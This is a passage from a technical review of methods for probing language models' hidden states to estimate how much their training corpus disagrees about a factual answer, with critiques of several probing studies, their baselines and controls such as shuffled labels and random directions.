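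Every label recorded whether the model's own answer was correct, so the study does not show whether any of these directions reflects disagreement in the corpus. A conflict probe should be trained on many relations at once, since a probe trained on questions about bridges may fail on questions about birthdays. Larger models did not give clearly better predictions, so small models with public corpora are a reasonable place to start. Instruction-tuned models gave higher accuracy than base models, but a base model is still the better choice for studying its corpus.

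### Predicting corpus entropy from a text encoder

Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to using corpus entropy as a training target. They aimed to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter encoder whose weights stay fixed, turns each question into 768 numbers. Learned matrices project these into three vectors of 384 numbers, one for the prediction and one for each kind of uncertainty. A small neural network, or head, then converts each uncertainty vector into an estimate.

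The heads have separate parameters and targets. The epistemic head learns to predict the size of the prediction error. The aleatoric head learns to predict the entropy of the labels by minimising squared error, which is the ridge regression loss without the penalty. Other terms in the objective push the two heads' inputs to be orthogonal and their outputs to be uncorrelated.

For three datasets of reviews, hate speech and emotions, the entropy comes from disagreement among human annotators, and for MAQA* and AmbigQA* it comes from Tomov and colleagues' corpus counts.

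| Method | Rank correlation with corpus answer entropy (MAQA*, AmbigQA*) | AUROC for detecting errors (MAQA*, AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.63, 0.58 |
| CBDL, the best of the other baselines | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Separate heads | 0.45, 0.42 | 0.74, 0.71 |
| Separate heads, no orthogonal projection or decorrelation penalty | 0.91, 0.58 | Not reported |

The correlations of 0.45 and 0.42 suggest that the text of a question gives some indication of how varied its answers are. They can't show that a generative model stores the split among answers, because DistilBERT is not generative and the system never uses a generative model's hidden states. The baselines also ran on DistilBERT, so their figures of 0.22 and 0.19 don't measure how well a large language model's semantic entropy follows its corpus. The AUROC column concerns prediction errors and doesn't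 directly measure conflict.

The paper lists every question in MAQA* and AmbigQA* as a test question and none as a training question. If the head trained on the same questions it was later tested on, the high correlation of 0.91 in the last row shows how well it fits known entropies rather than how well it predicts new ones. The same doubt applies to 0.45 and 0.42. The results therefore may not show that keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart makes predictions of corpus entropy much less accurate.

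The paper also contradicts itself about the training target. It says in the hyperparameter description that corpus-derived entropy supervised the aleatoric head on these two datasets, but in the results discussion it treats the correlations as meaningful because corpus entropy was not the supervision target. Because neither the training target nor the split is clear, the correlations are weak evidence that corpus entropy can be predicted.

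A test on the restaurant reviews is more useful for designing a probe. When the researchers removed the loss that trains the aleatoric head on annotator entropy, the head's correlation with that entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.25. Giving an uncertainty estimate its own parameters is evidently not enough to make it reflect ambiguity. This supports training the probe directly on the corpus measure, rather than training it on something else and hoping its output correlates with the measure.

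### Predicting counts from linear representations

Merullo and colleagues did use a model's own training corpus, but to predict how often a fact occurs rather than how much its answers conflict. Their starting point is that some relations have a simple form inside a model. Take "Miles Davis plays the", which the model completes with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the hidden state for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and $o$ the final hidden state, from which the model computes its next word. For some relations, one linear formula

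$$o \approx Ws + b$$

works for nearly every subject. The researchers estimated $W$ by averaging, over eight examples, the derivatives of $o$ with respect to $s$. One measure of the formula's quality, called causality, is how often it can guide an edit of $s$ that makes the model name a chosen different object, such as the guitar.

They then counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the public corpus used to train the OLMo family of models. The search covered about two trillion tokens and took roughly a day on 900 processors. Across relations, the average count correlated with causality at 0.82. Linear formulas worked almost perfectly for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred more than about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, this held at every stage of training they examined.

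Next, they predicted counts from the model with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were several measures of how well the linear formula worked, the model's accuracy, and the log-probability of the correct answer. Its estimates of how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurred anywhere in the corpus were typically off by a factor of about 8 on new relations, compared with about 67 without the linear measures.

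Measuring conflict requires counting how often the subject and answer occur together, not just how often the object occurs, because "1887" appears in many documents that have nothing to do with the bridge. For these co-occurrences, the predictions were only slightly better than always predicting the average, and were typically off by a factor of about 7. Errors of that size could turn counts of 60, 30 and 10 into 9, 210 and 10, raising the share of 1889 from 0.3 to 0.92.

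Errors in the estimates for rival answers to one question might partly cancel, because the answers share a subject. The study considered only one object for each subject, so it can't show whether they do. But the estimates can be erratic. The predictor estimated the frequency of "Princess Diana" as 5,826 from Prince William's entry and 131 from Prince Harry's, while the true count was 27,094. Predicting the entropy directly seems better than estimating each count and combining them.

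### When the corpus is closed

The more ambitious use of such methods is to learn about training data that a developer has not released. Merullo and colleagues tested this by treating GPT-J as a closed model. They trained the predictor on OLMo-7B, applied it to GPT-J without using any counts from GPT-J's corpus, and scaled the results by the number of tokens each model had trained on. They could check the predictions because GPT-J's corpus, the Pile, is public. They also ran the test from GPT-J to OLMo-7B.

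| Predicted count | Trained on, tested on | Linear measures | Log-probability and accuracy | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | OLMo, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object alone | GPT-J, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with object | OLMo, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | GPT-J, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

*Share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count. The last column is the result of always predicting the average count from the training data.*

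The predictor clearly transferred from OLMo to GPT-J for counts of objects alone. For counts of subjects with objects, it beat the average count by 19 points in one direction and 1 point in the other, and most of these percentages have a margin of error of about 10 points. So the signal is real, but it is weakest for the subject-object counts needed to study conflict.

The weights of a conflict probe trained on OLMo are useless for GPT-J, even if the two models' hidden-state vectors have the same length, because the 500th coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in the other. Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by using inputs that mean the same thing in every model, such as causality. A researcher could also run both models on the same few thousand questions and fit a linear map from GPT-J's hidden states to OLMo's, which requires no support counts. The OLMo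 probe could then be applied to the mapped vectors. Whether the map preserves the information about conflict is untested.

A simpler approach is to train the probe on the closed model's own hidden states, with entropies from a substitute corpus such as Wikipedia as the target. The probe then estimates how divided the answers in Wikipedia are, which will be wrong wherever the real training data differ. Entropy is in one respect easier to transfer than a count, because it depends only on each answer's share and so needs no adjustment for corpus size. All these methods require the model's weights to compute hidden states, so they can't be used if a developer offers only text output.

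Whichever method researchers choose, they should test it as in the GPT-J example, by treating a second open corpus as closed, making predictions, and then checking them against counts from that corpus. The most informative questions are those on which the two corpora differ. Suppose the documents in Dolma, OLMo's corpus, agree on a bridge's opening year, while those in the Pile, GPT-J's corpus, are evenly split. A probe that has only learned which kinds of question tend to cause disagreement would give both models about the same estimate. Only a higher estimate for GPT-J would suggest that the method detects something about the text GPT-J was trained on.

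## Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can predict corpus answer entropy on new questions by detecting something that tends to accompany conflict, such as the subject's fame. Its score is evidence about conflict only after the researcher has measured how well such features predict entropy on their own.

### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

Popularity is probably the most serious shortcut, because hidden states carry a lot of information about it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors a model makes without using anything it has learned about the subject. In LLaMA-3-8B, the subject's Wikipedia page views alone separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe on the last token's hidden state did not do much better, at 0.93.

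Corpus entropy also rises with the amount of text, even if writers are equally reliable about every subject. Suppose each document about a bridge gives the true year with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives one particular wrong year. With one document, the entropy is 0. With two, it averages 0.22, and with hundreds it approaches 0.50. A probe that detected only the amount of text would appear to detect conflict. To test for this, the researcher groups questions with about the same total support and computes the rank correlation within each group. If the correlation vanishes, the probe was detecting the amount of text.

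Relation type is another shortcut, and testing on held-out relations exposes it. A quicker check is to predict each question's entropy using the average for its relation in the training set, then see how much better the probe does.

A probe can pass a test on held-out relations by learning the type of answer instead of whether the corpus supports conflicting answers. If the researcher holds out "year opened" but trains on "year founded" and "year of birth", the probe can still learn that years are more disputed than names. To prevent this, the researcher can hold out every relation whose answer is a date, then repeat the test for names, places and quantities.

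The number of candidate answers limits how high the entropy can be. A probe could improve its score by detecting that "Name one member of the band" has more possible answers than "What is the capital?" Scoring the probe only on questions with exactly two supported answers removes this advantage, because entropy then depends entirely on how support is split between the two.

Question wording matters most when disputed questions come from one dataset and settled ones from another, since any consistent difference in phrasing reveals which dataset a question came from. Using the same templates for both prevents this. The researcher can also word each question in five ways. Rewording a question doesn't change its corpus counts, so the probe's estimates should vary much less between wordings of one question than between questions.

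How much answer type or the number of candidates would inflate a conflict probe's score is unknown, so the tests for them are precautions.

### Simpler predictors to beat

A text-only classifier measures several shortcuts at once. In its simplest form, it reads the question with the subject's name removed ("In what year did ___ open?"), which leaves only the relation, answer type and wording. A stronger version feeds the full question to a separate text encoder, such as the DistilBERT model that Mukherjee and colleagues used. If the encoder does as well as the probe, the score is no evidence that the generative model retained anything specific about its own corpus. (The encoder learned from text too, so it may recognise controversial subjects.)

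Another baseline predicts entropy from total support alone. It should be able to fit a curve, because entropy rises quickly with the first few documents and then levels off.

The model's output entropy is the hardest baseline to beat, because it would equal the corpus entropy if the model matched the corpus exactly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a probe with the entropy of the first answer token on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. They tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, and told the models that they could reply "I don't know". Each model gave its most likely answer and five sampled answers. The probe read the last token of the prompt and learned to predict whether any of the six answers was correct.

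| What the scores had to separate | Result (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Errors that varied between samples from errors the model kept repeating | Entropy better: 0.69–0.87, against 0.59–0.71 for the probe |
| Errors with a correct answer among the six from errors without one | Probe better by 0.13 in LLaMA and 0.17 in Gemma, but not in Qwen |
| The same, with "I don't know" replies included | Probe better by 0.09 to 0.37 |
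| All questions with a correct answer among the six from all without one | Probe better by 0.15 in LLaMA and 0.11 in Gemma, equal in Qwen |

Entropy outperformed the probe in the comparison closest to measuring how widely answers are spread, although its lead in Qwen was not statistically clear. Adding the probe to entropy in this comparison changed the AUROC by only −0.01, 0.02 and −0.03 in the three models. The probe was at a disadvantage because its training labels recorded whether a correct answer was available, not whether the errors varied.

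The probe has an advantage with "I don't know" replies because those replies accounted for 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer, and a model that is certain to reply "I don't know" has low entropy. All the labels came from the models' own answers, so the experiment does not measure conflict in a corpus.

A conflict probe should therefore improve on output entropy, not just correlate with the corpus measure. Suppose the probe's estimates have a correlation of 0.45 with corpus entropy, output entropy has a correlation of 0.40 with it, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation between the probe and corpus entropy, holding output entropy constant, is

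$$\frac{0.45-0.40\times0.80}{\sqrt{(1-0.40^2)(1-0.80^2)}}\approx0.24 .$$

About half of the apparent correlation disappears. The same calculation can be done with total support or the text-only classifier's prediction instead of output entropy.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher shuffles the training entropies among the questions, trains the same probe on them, and scores it on the real test entropies. Repeating this many times shows what scores can arise by chance. The researcher can also shuffle entropies only among questions of the same relation. This preserves each relation's average, so the probe can still learn which relations have high average entropy. The difference between the real probe's score and this control's score estimates how much the real probe learned beyond differences between relations.

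Random directions need no training. The researcher draws random weights, applies them to the hidden states and scores the output the same way as the probe's output.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how much this control can change a conclusion. Some fact-checking systems have a language model split a passage into single claims before checking each one. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies of well-known people with one year altered, and told it to correct anything it knew to be wrong. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered year in 62.

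Yen then tried to separate these two groups with a probe trained on a different task. In each pair of training prompts, one prompt had a passage that contradicted the usual answer to a question, and the other had a passage that didn't. At the model's last layer, the probe separated the restored years from the copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

That result is weaker evidence of a shared signal for conflict than it looks, because AUROCs also vary widely for random directions at the same layer. The middle 95% of 1,000 random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. If each claim had received an independent random score, the range would have been only about 0.41 to 0.59.

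A rough calculation shows how random directions can do so well. Let $r$ be the distance between the average vectors of the two groups, divided by the typical distance of a claim's vector from its own group's average. If the vectors vary in many directions and scores along each direction are roughly normal, the AUROC of a random direction is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r z}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is a standard normal random number. With $r=1$, the middle 95% of AUROCs runs from 0.08 to 0.92, close to the range that Yen found. Two groups of similar texts can easily differ this much for reasons unrelated to conflict. Yen offers a related explanation, that a few high-variance directions separate the groups, but did not test it.

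Yen also corrected for having tried 21 layers. If $m$ of $K$ random directions score at least as far from 0.5 as the probe, the p-value for one layer is

$$p=\frac{1+m}{K+1},$$

and the Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the 21 p-values by 21. With 2,000 directions drawn evenly from all orientations, only the last layer remained significant, at an adjusted p-value of 0.02. Drawing directions that varied in the same way as the probe's training vectors gave the same conclusion. When they varied in the same way as the claim vectors, no layer was significant, and the last layer's adjusted p-value was 0.15.

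Yen used 100 shuffled-label probes, which is too few to produce a p-value below $21/101\approx0.21$ after adjusting for 21 layers, however good the real probe was. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 419 shuffled-label probes.

Other controls show that the contrast was easy to detect. Probes trained directly on the claims scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. They also scored 1.00 at identifying which version of the biographies a claim came from, even among claims that agreed with their source. A separate model that only compared each claim with its source passage scored 0.998. This is the study's closest equivalent to a text-only baseline, although the labels make its task almost trivial.

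On claims without conflict, the probe separated recalled details from copied ones with an AUROC of only 0.67 at the last layer, so the difference between recall and copying does not seem to explain the 0.98. However, the two tests used different types of content, and Yen did not check whether the last layer's signal merely reflects the next token. The study offers weak evidence of a shared signal at one layer of one model.

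Mistakes in preparing the data can also change the result. When Yen split the training examples at random, the two nearly identical prompts in a pair often ended up on opposite sides of the split with opposite labels. Accuracy at one layer was then 24%, compared with 56% when each pair stayed together. On a Mistral model, the probe performed at chance when the beginning-of-text token was accidentally added twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the chosen layer and the score.

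### Conflict with the prompt is a different property

Yen's probe learned to detect context-memory conflict, and finding that signal does not show that the corpus contains conflicting answers. A passage in the prompt can contradict what the model learned even if the corpus answer entropy is 0. If the prompt contains only the question, there is no context-memory conflict, even when the corpus supports conflicting answers.

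The usual training data include each question twice, once with a conflicting passage and once without. Both versions have the same corpus entropy, so a probe cannot use it to tell them apart and is not trained to detect it.

The two kinds of conflict could still be related. A passage that gives 1890 as the answer might disturb the hidden states less if that answer had already appeared in ten of the model's pretraining documents. To test this, one can score a context-memory probe against corpus entropy, using the same passage-free prompts and controls as for any other conflict probe.

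### Transfer to new domains, wordings and models

Even for context-memory conflict, a probe trained in one domain may not work in another. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, then tested them on programming tasks. A typical conflicting programming prompt stated that a Python function the model would normally use no longer existed. They used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

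Probes trained and tested on the same kind of task were right more than 99% of the time in the later layers of the 8B model. Probes trained on questions and tested on code had accuracy close to 50% at most layers. Accuracy was higher in a group of layers in the 8B model, where it peaked at 80.65% at layer 20 before returning to 50% at layer 22.

At many layers, accuracy on code was exactly 50.00% across five runs. Half the code examples contained a conflict, so the probe had probably given every prompt the same label, which may reflect only a poor cut-off. At layer 23 of the 3B model, accuracy was 28.41%, so the probe's direction did separate the code prompts, but in reverse. Swapping the labels would have given about 72%.

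Bae and colleagues infer that a general representation of conflict begins to emerge in larger models. Their evidence comes mainly from four neighbouring layers in one model. Yen's results show that an untrained direction might also separate the code prompts at some layers, so this evidence needs a comparison with random directions.

Tests on medical questions give a better idea of which changes most reduce a probe's performance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. They took 500 questions from the MedQA dataset and had a language model rewrite each in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language. They trained the probes on the textbook versions and changed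 one thing at a time.

| Change between training and test | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

These figures are not fully comparable. Mishra and colleagues reported results from the layer that did best on the test questions for each writing style, but kept the layer chosen on MedQA for the other datasets. This may have made style changes look less harmful than dataset changes. They also rewrote MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format and found that the difference in format did not explain the largest fall. They suggest that part of the probe's signal depends on the dataset's structure.

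These drops are for answer correctness, and may be larger or smaller for corpus conflict. They are still a reason to test a conflict probe on a question set that someone else wrote, as well as on paraphrases of the original questions.

The medical probes beat token entropy and agreement between samples by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC, but did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability of "yes". This suggests another baseline for a conflict probe, in which the researcher asks the model whether sources disagree about when the bridge opened and uses its probability of "yes" as the score.

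Transfer between models looks more promising. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma on neutral text, then used them to apply one model's probes to another. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. But AUROC compresses differences near 1. Measured by the distance between the two groups' scores, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%.

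This supports the idea of training a conflict probe on an open model and mapping it to a model with undisclosed training data. But the maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in hidden states on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. The unexplained variance could easily include the information about how support in a corpus is split between conflicting answers.

### Agreement in the text and truth

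Even a perfect conflict probe would be poor at detecting false answers, because hidden states can look much the same when a model recalls a fact correctly and when a learned association leads it to a false answer. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama's name often occurs with Chicago in the training text.

To find wrong answers associated with a prompt's subject, researchers collected 12,293 factual prompts and blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. They classified a wrong answer as associated if this changed the output distribution more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B produced 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

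| Method | Associated errors (LLaMA, Mistral) | Unassociated errors (LLaMA, Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69, 0.63 | 0.93, 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.86, 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.87, 0.84 |

*AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.*

Some of the overlap follows from the method, which selects associated errors because they depend on the subject about as much as correct recall does. But disrupting the hidden states of the subject's name, a test not used in the selection, also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. The probe's score of 0.69 is above chance, so the overlap is large but not complete.

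A conflict probe can't fill this gap, because corpus answer entropy doesn't depend on which answer is true.

Co-occurrence searches can also corrupt the training target by mistaking association for support. For example, a search would count a passage about Obama's career in Chicago as support for Chicago as his birthplace. A probe trained on such counts might learn how strongly a subject is associated with other names rather than whether documents disagree. Checking the probe against a sample of hand-corrected entropies would reveal this.

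### Training on known ratios

A stronger test is to set the ratios of competing answers and see whether a probe can recover them. Researchers could adapt the earlier idea of ten biographies per fictional person. They would randomly assign each of 5,000 people a split between two universities, from 10–0 to 5–5, and vary nothing else. Everyone would then have a total support of 10, and names, relations and wording could predict the split only by chance.

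The probe then trains on some of the people and predicts the split for the rest. For splits from 10–0 to 5–5, the entropies are 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.69 nats. Since 6–4 and 5–5 splits have almost the same entropy, the leading answer's share is also worth predicting.

The model before this extra training is a good control because it has never seen the biographies, so a probe on its hidden states should fail. With 1,000 test people, a useless probe would have a correlation within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time, and a clearly higher correlation would mean that information about the splits had leaked into the test. The researchers could also write 50 biographies for another group, using the same proportions. If the probe detects conflict rather than the amount of text, its estimates for a given split should be similar in both groups.

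If the trained model reproduces the splits in its answers, its output entropy already shows them and the probe adds little. The probe is more informative after instruction tuning has led the model to give the same university every time. If the probe still recovered the original split, that would show that the hidden states retain information that no longer appears in the answers.

Earlier experiments with set ratios do not show whether a probe can recover the ratio. Pham and colleagues came close to testing this with their fictional biographies, but they used only even splits, so there was no range of ratios to recover. The people with conflicting biographies also had two biographies each, while the others had one, so conflict and total support varied together. Experiments with uneven ratios, such as those on false solutions to mathematics problems, measured the models' answers or probabilities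 rather than what a probe could recover.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even if the probe passes the test with known ratios, the model may not use the split when it answers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the answers change.

A direction that is good for decoding a property may be poor for changing it. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state equals the property plus noise, and another coordinate contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. But moving the hidden state along that direction also changes the second coordinate, which does not depend on the property. The difference between the average vectors of the two classes is a better choice because it involves only the first coordinate.

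Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in real models. They tested directions ranging from a probe that corrects for noise to the plain difference of averages, and adjusted the strength of each so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but the directions that changed behaviour most were always closer to the difference of averages. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages. In Gemma, the difference of averages barely detected truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, yet it changed the model's answers.

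For a conflict probe trained with ridge regression, increasing the penalty $\lambda$ has a similar effect to moving along this series. The weights approach the direction given by each coordinate's covariance with corpus entropy. Researchers should therefore change the hidden states along the directions found with several penalties, even if only one penalty gives the best predictions. If none of these directions changes the answers, the model might still use the information in a way that no single direction captures.

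For the Aldermoor Bridge, increasing the conflict signal should move probability from 1887 to 1889 and 1890. If the probability goes to years that no document gives, such as 1874, the direction probably controls general uncertainty instead. This test also needs random directions of matched strength as a control. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed models towards "I don't know", the share of those replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers had varied. Random directions raised it by 1 to 9 points.
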